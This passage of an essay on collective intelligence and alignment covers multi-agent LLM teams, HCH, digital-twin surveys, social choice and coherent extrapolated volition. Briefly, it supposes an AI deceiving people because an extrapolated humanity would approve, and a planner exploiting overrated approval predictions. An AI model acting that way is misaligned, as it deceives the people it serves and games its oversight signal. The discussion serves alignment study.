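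Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. A simple model of conformity suggests one reason. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, supposes that in each round of discussion, agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one with probability a, and agents with the right answer switch to a wrong one with probability b. Discussion then lowers accuracy whenever the share of agents who start out right is above

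p* = a / (a + b)

If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the threshold is 75 percent. A group that starts at 60 percent improves to 66 percent after one round, but one that starts at 80 percent drops to 78 because it loses more right answers than it gains. The model leaves out that real agents surely take some account of how many others agree with them. The 45 percent figure is only a rough guide too. Some teams did better than single agents on the office tasks, where single agents scored well above 45 percent, and others did much worse on the command-line tasks, where single agents scored below it.

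Errors spread most in teams where nobody checked them. Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams of separate agents but only 4.4-fold under a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. Failed tasks increased only about 1.1- to 1.3-fold. Teams whose members checked each other still made 22.7 percent fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while separate agents made slightly more. This supports the idea that a tree can contain its mistakes if people at each level check the work from the level below.

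Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains only about 37 percent of the variation in performance on data not used to fit it, although it picks the best design 87 percent of the time. Two of the six task sets had only 20 tasks each, and no team had more than nine agents. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025, and the check on newer models covered only web research. Better models may well benefit less from teams on these tasks, since more of them will pass the 45 percent mark alone. In a comparison of two Gemini models, the stronger one's debating team performed best with fewer agents than the weaker one's. But people will also give better models harder tasks, on which teams might help again.

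### How much of the gain is teamwork?

A team makes many calls to a model, and part of its advantage may come simply from trying more often. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies for this effect. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single attempt by one agent. In 53 of these, the team's lead disappeared when the single agent could try several times and give its most common answer. In one of the audited studies, a single attempt was right 67.0 percent of the time, a team that debated 71.5 percent, and a vote among five separate attempts 74.7 percent. The debate had begun with five such attempts, so the agents would have done better to vote on those than to debate.

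The audit includes a theorem that bears directly on HCH. Let Y be the correct answer, X₀ the material that every member reads, X₁ to X_K the evidence that only single members hold, and H the record of everything they say to each other. If the private evidence adds nothing about Y to what everyone has already read, then neither does the conversation:

if I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X₀) = 0, then I(Y; H | X₀) = 0

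Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Pieces of evidence can also be useless until they are combined. Suppose three members have each seen a different toss of a fair coin and want to know whether the number of heads was odd. Any two of them can pool what they saw and still learn nothing about the answer, but all three together can work it out with certainty.

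A million Hughs with the same memories and the same question have no private evidence, so this theorem implies that they would learn nothing from talking to each other. This is a weaker objection to HCH than it seems, because the theorem describes ideal reasoners, who see every consequence of what they have read, while HCH is meant to give a limited reasoner more time. A proof contains no information that the axioms lack, but people still need years to find one. If the workers can also look things up, each may read different sources and have new evidence to share.

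Agents sometimes fail to pool such evidence. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with an open model, debaters who each held part of the evidence did better than a group of separate samples with a smaller budget, but worse than random guessing among the four possible answers.

Other comparisons from 2026 disagree about whether teams use computing power better than single agents. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens, or word fragments, to answer questions that required several facts in sequence. Across three families of models and five team designs, the single agent did as well or better, unless something impaired its use of the material it was given. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that teams use computing power better when researchers choose the best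 number of agents and rounds for the amount available, which an earlier comparison had not done. Both results can be true, since a badly sized team may lose to a single agent that a well-sized team would beat.

The exception in the first of these studies matters more for HCH than the study's main finding, because a person with one hour can't make good use of a thousand pages. He is in much the same position as an agent that has lost track of its material, so splitting the work may help.

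The most encouraging result for factored cognition comes from programming with proofs. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes code together with a proof that the code is correct, and that splits hard problems into subgoals. Its experiments compared giving more calls to one team with starting a second team from scratch. When agents worked in sequence, starting a second team became better after about 22 calls. With subgoals, it became better only after about 1,200, though the test used one model and only two copies of the system. Formal proof is unusually well suited to being split up, because a subgoal states exactly what a worker has to prove and a computer can check the result. Each worker therefore needs little context, and false steps are caught.

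Some of the large projects from 2026 that Genewein and colleagues list look similar. AI systems translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in less than two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted repairs for them. A programmer can divide work like that by file or by flaw, and test much of it automatically. The tram line is harder, because there is no test for whether the first Hugh asked the right ten questions.

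### From AI agents to uploads

Unlike these agents, uploads could remember last month's work, learn a colleague's strengths and notice when somebody sounded unsure, all of which ought to help a team. An agent starts each task with only what fits into its context, the text that the model can take in at once, and a message from another agent may be all it knows about that agent's work. Uploads who work together for years should therefore lose less to coordination than the teams that Kim and colleagues tested, though nobody can say how much less. They would still have to do the serial part of a job one step at a time.

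HCH lacks most of these advantages. Its workers start from a saved state, keep no memories of earlier questions and never meet. They are more like today's agents than like colleagues, so the results on agents apply to HCH better than to any other collective of uploads. The relay players had ordinary human social skills but no chance to use them in ten minutes.

Two differences count in favour of HCH. First, communication in the agent teams grew faster than the number of members. According to the formula that Kim and colleagues fitted, a team of ten would need about 157 rounds of reasoning, compared with about 7 for a single agent. In HCH, a worker deals with at most eleven others, the one who asked him and the ten he asks, however large the tree is. Second, the agent teams had to divide a fixed budget, whereas each worker in HCH adds another hour. A fairer comparison would be with one upload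 who thinks for all 127 years. On the evidence from agents, that upload would probably do better on problems whose steps depend on each other, but it would also have 127 years in which to drift.

Longer shifts would be a compromise. If each worker worked for one 40-hour week and the tree had four levels below the first person, 11,111 workers would do about 444,000 hours of thinking, 40 percent as much as the million who had an hour each. A week is long enough to read a textbook, try an approach that fails and start again. It is also far shorter than the twenty years David would allow his copies, so Hugh would probably be much the same person at the end. Nobody knows whether a week is long enough for the kind of insight that takes a mathematician months.

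## Simulated citizens built from interviews and survey answers

Every worker in HCH is a mind that runs for an hour. A collective would need less computation if it consisted of preference profiles, and a rule for adding up the predictions made from them, instead of running minds. Researchers have already made such profiles, which they usually call digital twins, for a few thousand people.

### How researchers make a profile

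*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes the usual method. A person answers a long survey, and researchers give the record to a language model and ask it to answer further questions as that person would. They hold back some of the person's real answers and compare them with the model's predictions. The same model can simulate everyone, because only the record in the prompt changes from person to person.

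Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) also used interviews in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. In the summer of 2024 they recruited 1,052 American adults, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours, asking for their life story and following up on their answers. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The paper first appeared as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, and a later revision repeats the simulations with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

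The interviews contain the answer to only about one survey question in ten. For another four in ten, they contain evidence from which the model can infer a likely answer. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For the remaining half, the model has to rely on general knowledge about people. Longer interviews bring diminishing returns. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 percent of each transcript, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent.

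### Measuring a profile against its owner

The first version of the study became known for an accuracy of 85 percent. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, this is a normalised figure. People don't always repeat their own answers, so Park and colleagues compared each profile's accuracy with its owner's consistency. Suppose that Maria answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later. If her profile matches 68 of her original answers, its raw accuracy is 68 percent and its normalised accuracy is

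68 / 80 = 85 percent

The revised study gives raw figures for the General Social Survey. Dividing each by the participants' average consistency gives the last column.

| Source of the prediction | Raw accuracy | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% | 75% |
| Profile from demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Profile from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
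| Profile from interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% |
| The participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Normalising makes every method look good. Even a program that uses no information about Maria and always gives the most popular answer scores 75 percent. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that program's score and Maria's own a profile closes. The best profiles close (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or about two thirds, of the gap, while profiles made from demographic facts close about a twentieth.

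A normalised score of 100 percent would not mean perfect prediction either. Suppose Maria is torn about a question and says yes seven times out of ten, depending on her mood. Two of her answers agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while a profile that always answers yes is right 70 percent of the time. Its normalised score on that question would be 0.70 / 0.58, or 121 percent, even though it can't predict the days when she says no.

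Rich profiles did not help in the games, where participants made decisions such as how much money to share with another player. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from profiles with both interview and survey answers differed from the real choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the group's average for everybody gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The simulated players favoured the most profitable options more than the real participants did. This is a serious problem if a collective is meant to act on what people want, because a choice that costs someone money is arguably better evidence of what they want than a survey answer.

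Park and two of his co-authors later founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, but they collected the data first.

### The same people, new questions

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a similar, publicly available dataset. More than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and much else. Twins built from these records predicted held-back answers with 72 percent accuracy, or 88 percent after normalising.

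A team that included Toubia then gave the twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a piece of misinformation or accept an algorithm that screens job applicants. Their measure of accuracy gives credit for near misses. If Maria answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of six, so its accuracy is 83 percent.

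On this measure, the full twins scored 74.8 percent and twins with only 14 demographic facts scored 74.6 percent, so the hundreds of other answers about each person added almost nothing. The language model scored 73.4 percent with no personal information, and random answers scored 62.9 percent.

They did help somewhat in telling people apart. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they were modeled on. A correlation of 1 means the twins reproduce the differences between people perfectly, apart from a change of scale, and 0 means they don't help predict those differences. The average was 0.20 for full twins and about 0.15 for demographic ones. Squaring 0.20 gives 0.04, so on a typical outcome the full twins' answers account for about 4 percent of the variation between people.

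The twins' answers were closer to those the language model gave without any personal information than to those of the people they simulated. On average, they differed from the model's answers by 17.5 percent of the scale and from the people's by 25 percent. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the people's. The twins were more willing than the people to trust others, accept hiring by algorithm and pay taxes for healthcare. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

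Park and colleagues also found some of this, but only in their less detailed profiles. On the General Social Survey, answers from a profile built on demographic facts matched the bare model's answers 75 percent of the time and the real person's 61 percent. When the interview and survey were added, the answers matched the bare model's 64 percent of the time and the person's 73 percent.

Better models may explain part of the difference, since Peng and colleagues mainly used the older GPT-4.1. But they also tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, and their best average correlation was 0.23. The choice of questions probably matters more. Park and colleagues' success was on a famous survey about the kind of attitudes people describe in interviews, and even the newer model did no better in the games. Similarly, in *Funhouse Mirrors*, the twins stuck with the default option, as many people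 do, in a classic experiment that the model's training data probably described, but not in a newly designed one.

Other work suggests that a low average error can hide a lack of individuality. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) describes an attempt to predict people's personality scores from their own writing, in which many models' predictions stayed close to the average score. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis in which a few facts about each person predicted the twin's answers better than they predicted the person's own. For example, a churchgoing farmer's twin would answer more like a typical churchgoing farmer than the farmer himself would.

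### From one citizen to an electorate

A collective could still work with poor individual profiles if their errors cancelled out in the total. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested this on political choices. Augmented democracy is the idea that each citizen could have a software agent that votes on individual policies, so that citizens don't have to accept one party's whole programme.

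During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers on a website compared pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. They made 8,719 choices among 67 proposals. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then used them to predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and political leaning. The best model was right 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

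The researchers compared the models with a simple rule that assumes people always prefer their own candidate's policies. When left-wing volunteers chose between one of Lula's proposals and one from outside his programme, the rule was right 71 percent of the time and every model was right at least 80 percent of the time. The models also correctly predicted 65 to 77 percent of choices between two policies of the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction.

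The researchers calculated the whole group's win rate for each proposal, the share of its comparisons that it won. Win rates from a random 5 percent of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained roughly 30 percent of the variation in the full group's win rates. When a model trained on those 13 people filled in choices for a fifth of the others, the share explained rose to about 75 percent. When the researchers started with a quarter of the volunteers, the models added only 7 to 10 percentage points.

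So a model can get much more information out of a very small sample. But this measure, R², can be 100 percent even when the predictions exaggerate every difference, as when three proposals have true win rates of 45, 50 and 55 percent and a model predicts 20, 50 and 80. The volunteers were also not representative of Brazil, and Gudiño and colleagues conclude that language models are not ready for real use in augmented democracy.

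### When mistakes cancel and when they add up

Suppose that 60 percent of citizens support a new reservoir, and that each profile has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, whichever side its owner is on. Predicted support is then

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

Mistakes about supporters mostly cancel mistakes about opponents, so the simulated vote still produces the correct majority. With a million profiles, chance barely affects the result, and anyone who knows the error rate can use it to calculate the true level of support, 60 percent.

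Now suppose that the profiles lean towards yes, so that they are wrong about 20 percent of supporters and 40 percent of opponents. If only 45 percent of citizens want the reservoir, predicted support is

0.8 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.58

The reservoir wins a vote it should have lost, even though 69 percent of the profiles are right. More profiles would not help, because the new ones would be biased the same way.

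Profiles run on the same language model probably share such leanings, much as copies of one person share blind spots. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' average answer was off by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome. They calculate that averaging the answers of ten randomly chosen people would be about as inaccurate.

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran a larger test of totals in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026). It built twins with Claude Opus 4.6 and compared them with three of its own surveys. Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' totals missed the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points. Some of the worst misses arose because nearly all the twins gave the same answer. The figures on trade in the table below come from Pew's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026).

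| Opinion or intention | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| China benefits more than the US from their trade | 42% | 98% |
| Likely to follow the World Cup (Hispanic adults) | 43% | 97% |
| Favourable view of Israel (Republicans and leaners) | 58% | 95% |
| Abortion should be illegal in all cases | 11% | 0% |

Profiles can be nearly unanimous even if each one makes a sensible guess. If 58 percent of Republicans have a favourable view of Israel, "favourable" is the best guess about any Republican when nothing else is known. If every profile makes that guess, 58 percent of them are right, which is the highest rate possible without more information, but the count shows 100 percent of Republicans as favourable. *Answering the persona, not the person* suggests that a system first estimate the average answer for people like the profile's owner, then add realistic individual deviations. For yes-or-no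 questions, each profile could report a probability, and the count could add up the probabilities.

This would not correct a model whose probabilities are wrong, and different models are wrong in different ways. Pew found that GPT-5.1 made Americans look more extreme than they are, while Opus 4.6 made them look more moderate. Averaging the two might help where they err in opposite directions. But in the Brazilian study, taking the majority answer of several models worked no better than using one.

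*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a system that predicts how whole groups answer surveys. On new questions from familiar surveys, about 4.5 percent of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.1 percent for a statistical model based on demographics. The system uses no interviews or individual records, so although a government may be able to use it to learn what Belgians think, no individual Belgian could check how it had represented her.

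Pollsters can also correct shared errors by asking some real people the same question and measuring how far off their twins are. How many fewer people they need to ask depends on the correlation r between the twins' answers and those of the people they simulate. In the best case, with unlimited twins, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 − r², so at the average correlation of 0.20, a thousand people with twins give an estimate as precise as about 1,040 people without. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) argues that twins have to predict enough of the variation between people to justify the cost of the data and modelling.

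### Simulated deliberation

Counting predicted votes leaves out discussion, in which people hear arguments and change their minds. In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023), Jan Leike, who then worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, suggested a way to include it. AI systems already face questions of value, such as whether to refuse a request for a racist joke or what to say about abortion. Leike expected them to help with much more important decisions, including which scientific research to pursue.

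The public cannot debate every such question. Leike proposes having small groups of citizens deliberate on some of them with help from AI, training a language model to imitate the discussions, and using the model to simulate discussions of new questions. He suggests that developers could build this in the medium term and that it would greatly improve on the present situation. In his subtitle, he describes it as a step towards coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea of acting on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

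A simulated discussion could improve on a simulated poll if the model had learned which arguments change people's minds. Somebody could test this by withholding some real discussions from the model and comparing their conclusions with the simulated ones. The test would need a baseline like Maria's second survey, because two groups of real citizens discussing the same question may also reach different conclusions.

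Crude simulated citizens are easy to make but probably not very useful. For example, *democratic ai constitution round robin debate and synthesis* uses short prompts to make one model represent liberals, another represent environmentalists, and so on. A model told to stress environmental stewardship will do so, but a real environmentalist may also have a brother who works in a mine, and may give way on a point that whoever wrote the prompt thought essential.

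In *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) object to using language models in formal democratic decisions, however accurate the models are. On their view, taking part in a decision has a value of its own, which automation would remove, and people who disagree deeply need a procedure they can all see is fair. The losing side in an election can watch the count, but a citizen outvoted by a million profiles has to trust the model, the company that trained it and the accuracy of a million predictions about strangers. Lazar and Manuali are more hopeful about language models in informal public debate.

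The existing systems give her reasons for doubt. In the Brazilian study, some models gave the same answer less than 70 percent of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two policies. All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and graduates better than non-graduates, so even with one vote each, some citizens would get worse representation than others. A government that chose the model could also influence the result without changing any profiles.

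Defenders can reply that the alternative is often no consultation at all. Most people will never study 67 proposals, and elected representatives misjudge their voters too. This is a fair argument for using profiles as advice. A council could use them to predict which of forty draft plans people are likely to hate, then put the remaining three to a real vote. The argument is weaker for letting profiles cast binding votes, because an undetected error then becomes law.

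### Questions that the owner has never considered

A profile is most useful for questions its owner has never been asked, but it is also least reliable on them. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, found this in tests for the polling firm Verasight, which has a commercial interest in human respondents. Their digital twins came within about two points of real polls on approval of President Trump and voting for Congress, which pollsters ask about constantly, but were off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions.

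A twin's opinions go out of date even on familiar topics. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026) reports that real approval of Trump fell from 37 percent in January 2026 to 34 percent in April, while approval among the twins stayed at 46 percent. Nearly all of the error came from the Republicans' twins, 88 percent of which approved in both months. The twins missed the change because their profiles did not reflect the events that real people had reacted to. New interviews would help, but a collective that constantly needs them loses much of its advantage over asking people directly.

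When a question is new to everybody, a person's record may contain nothing relevant. Peng and colleagues compare the bare language model to a prior, the opinion one holds before seeing any evidence, which the personal record then adjusts. Without relevant evidence in the record, only the prior remains. Suppose somebody asks ten million profiles whether a copy of an uploaded person should inherit the original's house. Most of the people profiled have never thought about it. The profiles may still produce a clear majority, but it could be little more than the language model's prior, repeated millions of times.

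An honest simulated twin would often say that it doesn't know. In Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026), people chose "not sure" 16 percent of the time on opinion questions that offered it. Simulated twins chose it only 4 percent of the time, although their instructions said that it was realistic not to know about some topics.

The owner may also have no preference yet for the profile to predict. Asked about the house, Maria might say no at once, then talk to her sister and say yes a week later. A profile could aim to predict her first reaction or her considered view, but neither exists until she thinks about the question. An upload of Maria could spend a week thinking before it answered, while a profile has to predict her answer from only what she said earlier. Researchers can check such predictions by asking a sample of owners,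 but they can't do this for people who have died or can no longer answer.

### Why predicted opinions do not solve problems

Even perfect profiles would not amount to a superintelligence. Only 52 percent of Americans in Pew's survey knew that the First Amendment protects freedom of the press, while 98 percent of the twins gave the right answer, so the twins failed to predict how people would respond. An accurate profile has to reproduce its owner's ignorance, so a collective of perfect profiles would have only its owners' knowledge, along with their false beliefs. If asked how to cure Alzheimer's disease, the profiles of five hundred medical researchers would predict that the researchers don't know.

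Answers that look like preferences can also depend on mistaken beliefs. Someone who supports rent control may want cheaper housing and believe that rent control will provide it. If she is wrong, a government that follows her profile will enact rent control without giving her the cheaper housing she wanted. A profile could record her aims separately from her opinions about how to achieve them, but surveys usually mix the two.

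The obvious design, in which a capable AI system makes the plans and the profiles supply the goals by judging them, has two problems. The system will come up with plans that nobody has thought of before, and the profiles are least reliable on those. It will also search through a great many plans, so the one with the highest predicted approval is likely to be one that the profiles overrate.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that plans differ in true approval with variance τ², that the profiles' prediction errors have variance σ², and that both follow independent bell curves. If the winning plan's predicted approval is D points above average, its true approval is on average only

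D · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

points above average. If the two variances are equal, a plan that seems 30 points better than average is really about 15 points better. That is still a gain, and the planner could ask real citizens about the winner before acting. The model is too kind in one respect, however, because it treats errors as random. If all the profiles overrate plans that sound generous and modern, a planner that searches for approval will learn to write plans that sound generous and modern.

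## Coherent extrapolated volition and the weighting of opinions

A collective that adds up people's opinions, such as support for rent control, also adds up the mistakes behind them. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a goal for a superintelligent AI that would avoid this. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and it would act where those wishes agree. The same procedure could be tried to give a collective of uploads or profiles a single set of goals. In both cases, people may still want different things after correcting all their mistakes, and somebody has to decide how much each person counts.

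### What people would want if they knew more

Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is A and his volition is B, because he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out what he would want if he were better informed.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would extrapolate everybody in four ways. People would know more, think faster and better, and be more like the people they wish they were. For example, suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his decision if the hatred faded. CEV would leave that decision out. Finally, people would have "grown up farther together", so the extrapolation would include the conversations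 and friendships through which they influence each other.

In principle, the AI would start from a detailed model of each mind and estimate what that person would think after learning new facts, reflecting for a year or maturing for fifty. Uploads could actually live through those years, since fifty years take only six months at 100 times human speed. But David wanted to shut down the copies in his Em Collective after twenty years because people change, and CEV relies on some of the same changes. Yudkowsky's main safeguard is a measure he calls distance, which is how hard it would be to explain the later wish to the present person. Fred would accept box B at once. He might accept other wishes only after years of education, and he could never understand some of them. A wish also loses influence if it is unpredictable or contradicts itself.

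A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be a person. Yudkowsky hoped that the AI could avoid creating such models by predicting how populations would respond, for example by being 99 percent sure that between 78 and 82 percent of extrapolated people would agree to a proposal. However, the simulated citizens built so far were least reliable on questions that the people they simulated had never considered, and almost all of the questions in CEV would be of this kind.

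### Where the wishes agree and where they don't

Wishes cohere, in Yudkowsky's sense, when many people strongly and predictably want the same thing and few strongly oppose it. This differs from a majority vote, because a weak, confused preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 percent. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can follow. The AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

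Where people still disagree, the AI leaves the matter open. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives an example: nearly everyone would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, but people might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips but not interfere with their choice of toppings.

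Yudkowsky accepts that people might agree on nothing, and wants the AI to stop safely if so. The programmers could then try one or two other reasonable definitions of what people "want". They might also appoint a Last Judge, who would look at the outcome and could only approve it or stop the project. Arbital warns against trying a dozen definitions, because the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose flaws were hidden.

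Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect some agreement. Many disputes rest on errors of fact, which more knowledge would remove. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, since each side in a conflict wants to harm the other, while wishes for everyone to do well add up. This gives kind wishes an advantage in the total, but it does not show how much people would agree on beyond survival and basic comfort.

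He also describes religious terrorists who are programming a superintelligence and fear making a mistake. They and an atheist could not persuade each other to change values, but each side could advise the other to extrapolate all of humanity and expect to like the result. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) reads this as a story in which the two sides discover they want the same thing, and objects that human moralities belong to particular cultures and have no shared core. In the essay, though, the two sides agree only on the procedure, and the terrorists still hope it will lead everyone to Islam. The objection is still serious, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. Defenders can reply that CEV allows for this by leaving disagreements open, but without a shared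 core, CEV may have very little to act on.

A majority might also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky calls it a real possibility that 80 percent of extrapolated humanity would turn out selfish and vote to exclude the other 20 percent. He refuses to write a bill of rights to prevent this, because he would expect to get at least three of ten rights wrong. Arbital instead proposes a yes-or-no vote on the result, decided by the extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to the project. If the vote is no, the AI repeats the extrapolation without the parts of people that would disregard everyone else if they had unchecked power. If the second vote is also no, the project ends. This protects the 20 percent only if the contributors are kinder than the majority.

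*Position* (2026) would set a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which no extrapolated wish could override. If the AI concluded that an idealised humanity would approve of well-meant deception, CEV would let it deceive people, but the minimum standard would not. The argument for these standards is that almost any goal requires them. That is convincing for accuracy, but *Position* grants that honesty may not serve every goal, so somebody would still have to choose honesty for everyone else.

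### Three voters and a cycle

Extrapolation might remove every mistake and still leave preferences that no simple rule can combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) begins with three people who rank three options.

| Person | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three people each rank options A, B and C. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Although each person has a favourite, the group has none, because every option loses to another by two votes to one. If the group acted on these preferences, it would pay to exchange A for C, C for B, and then B for A, ending up with the option it started with and less money. The person who sets the order of voting can choose the winner. If A meets B first and the winner meets C, C wins. If B meets C first and the winner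 meets A, A wins.

If three people ranked three options at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings would produce a cycle. But the risk grows with the number of options, and a superintelligence would have an enormous number to choose from. Real preferences have more structure than random ones, which often makes cycles less likely. When the options lie along a line, like levels of pollution, and everybody prefers levels nearer to their own favourite, majorities do not cycle.

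Another voting rule would avoid the cycle, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule has some such defect. If there are at least three options, no procedure for turning individual rankings into a group ranking satisfies all of these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the procedure works for every possible combination of rankings.
- *Social ordering*: the result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
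- *Weak Pareto*: if everybody prefers A to B, so does the group.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no single person whose preferences the group always follows.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how its members rank A and B.

The last condition is the hardest to understand without an example. Under the Borda count, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Three voters rank the options A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A gets six points and B gets seven, so B wins. Now the last two voters change their ranking to B, A, C. A gets eight points and B still gets seven, so A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

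AI developers already use rules like this, often without choosing one. They usually train language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the standard method compresses these judgements into a single score, as if everyone shared one underlying opinion. Training therefore applies an implicit voting rule to people who disagree, as *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out.

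Arrow's theorem shows that no procedure can handle every possible combination of rankings. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) concludes from it that humanity has no coherent overall goal for an AI to serve, but this goes too far, because people's actual rankings may cause no trouble on the questions that matter most. The same paper grants that people share the goal of humanity's survival. Arrow's procedures also use only rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, but Amartya Sen later extended his framework to include comparisons of utility between people.

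### A majority that contradicts itself

Groups also have to combine beliefs, and majority voting can fail at this even when there are only two options. Suppose three citizens consider whether every copy of an upload is a separate person and whether every separate person should have a full vote. Anyone who accepts both claims has to conclude that every copy should have a full vote.

| | P | Q | P and Q |
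|---|---|---|---|
| First citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second citizen | Yes | No | No |
| Third citizen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Even when each member of a group is consistent, the majority can accept P, accept Q and reject "P and Q". This problem is called the discursive dilemma, and it extends beyond majority voting. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no rule that treats all members alike and all propositions alike can guarantee consistent group beliefs for every combination of consistent members.

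The group could vote only on the premises and accept what follows, but then every copy gets a vote even though two citizens out of three oppose it. Or it could vote only on the conclusion, but then it could not give a reason for its refusal to a copy who asks for a vote. A group agent therefore has to overrule its majority on something. Pettit thinks that a group that wants others to hold it to its word will often have to follow its votes on the premises.

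This is especially dangerous for a collective of profiles. An operator who asked the profiles about P and Q would get instructions to give copies the vote, but one who asked directly whether copies should vote would get the opposite instructions. Uploads could at least notice the contradiction and discuss it. CEV might remove the problem when P and Q are questions of fact, but more knowledge may not settle whether every person should have a vote.

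### Ann, Bob and the size of a preference

Rankings leave out how strongly people feel, and a rule that used this information could avoid cycles. If option X is worth 1 to Ann and nothing to Bob, and option Y is worth 0.6 to Bob and nothing to Ann, X wins because it has the higher total. Doubling all of Bob's numbers makes Y worth 1.2, so Y wins instead.

Economists usually measure the strength of a preference by the risks a person would take. If Bob thinks that getting Y for certain is as good as a 60 percent chance of Z, his favourite outcome, then Y is worth 0.6 on a scale where Z is worth 1, and 1.2 on a scale where Z is worth 2. Both scales predict the same choices, so switching between them changes nothing about Bob. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) explains that this method compares Bob's preferences only with each other, and that comparing them with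 Ann's requires a further assumption.

In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose that every member of a group has consistent preferences about risky options, in the sense that each maximises the expected value of some utility function U, and that the group does too. Suppose also that whenever all the members are indifferent between two options, so is the group. Then the group must be maximising a weighted sum:

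W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

This is a strong result from modest assumptions. A group that follows the formula never cycles, because it gives every option a number. If the group also has to follow unanimous preferences, it can choose positive weights for everyone. But the theorem does not determine the weights. X beats Y if

w(Ann) × 1 > w(Bob) × 0.6

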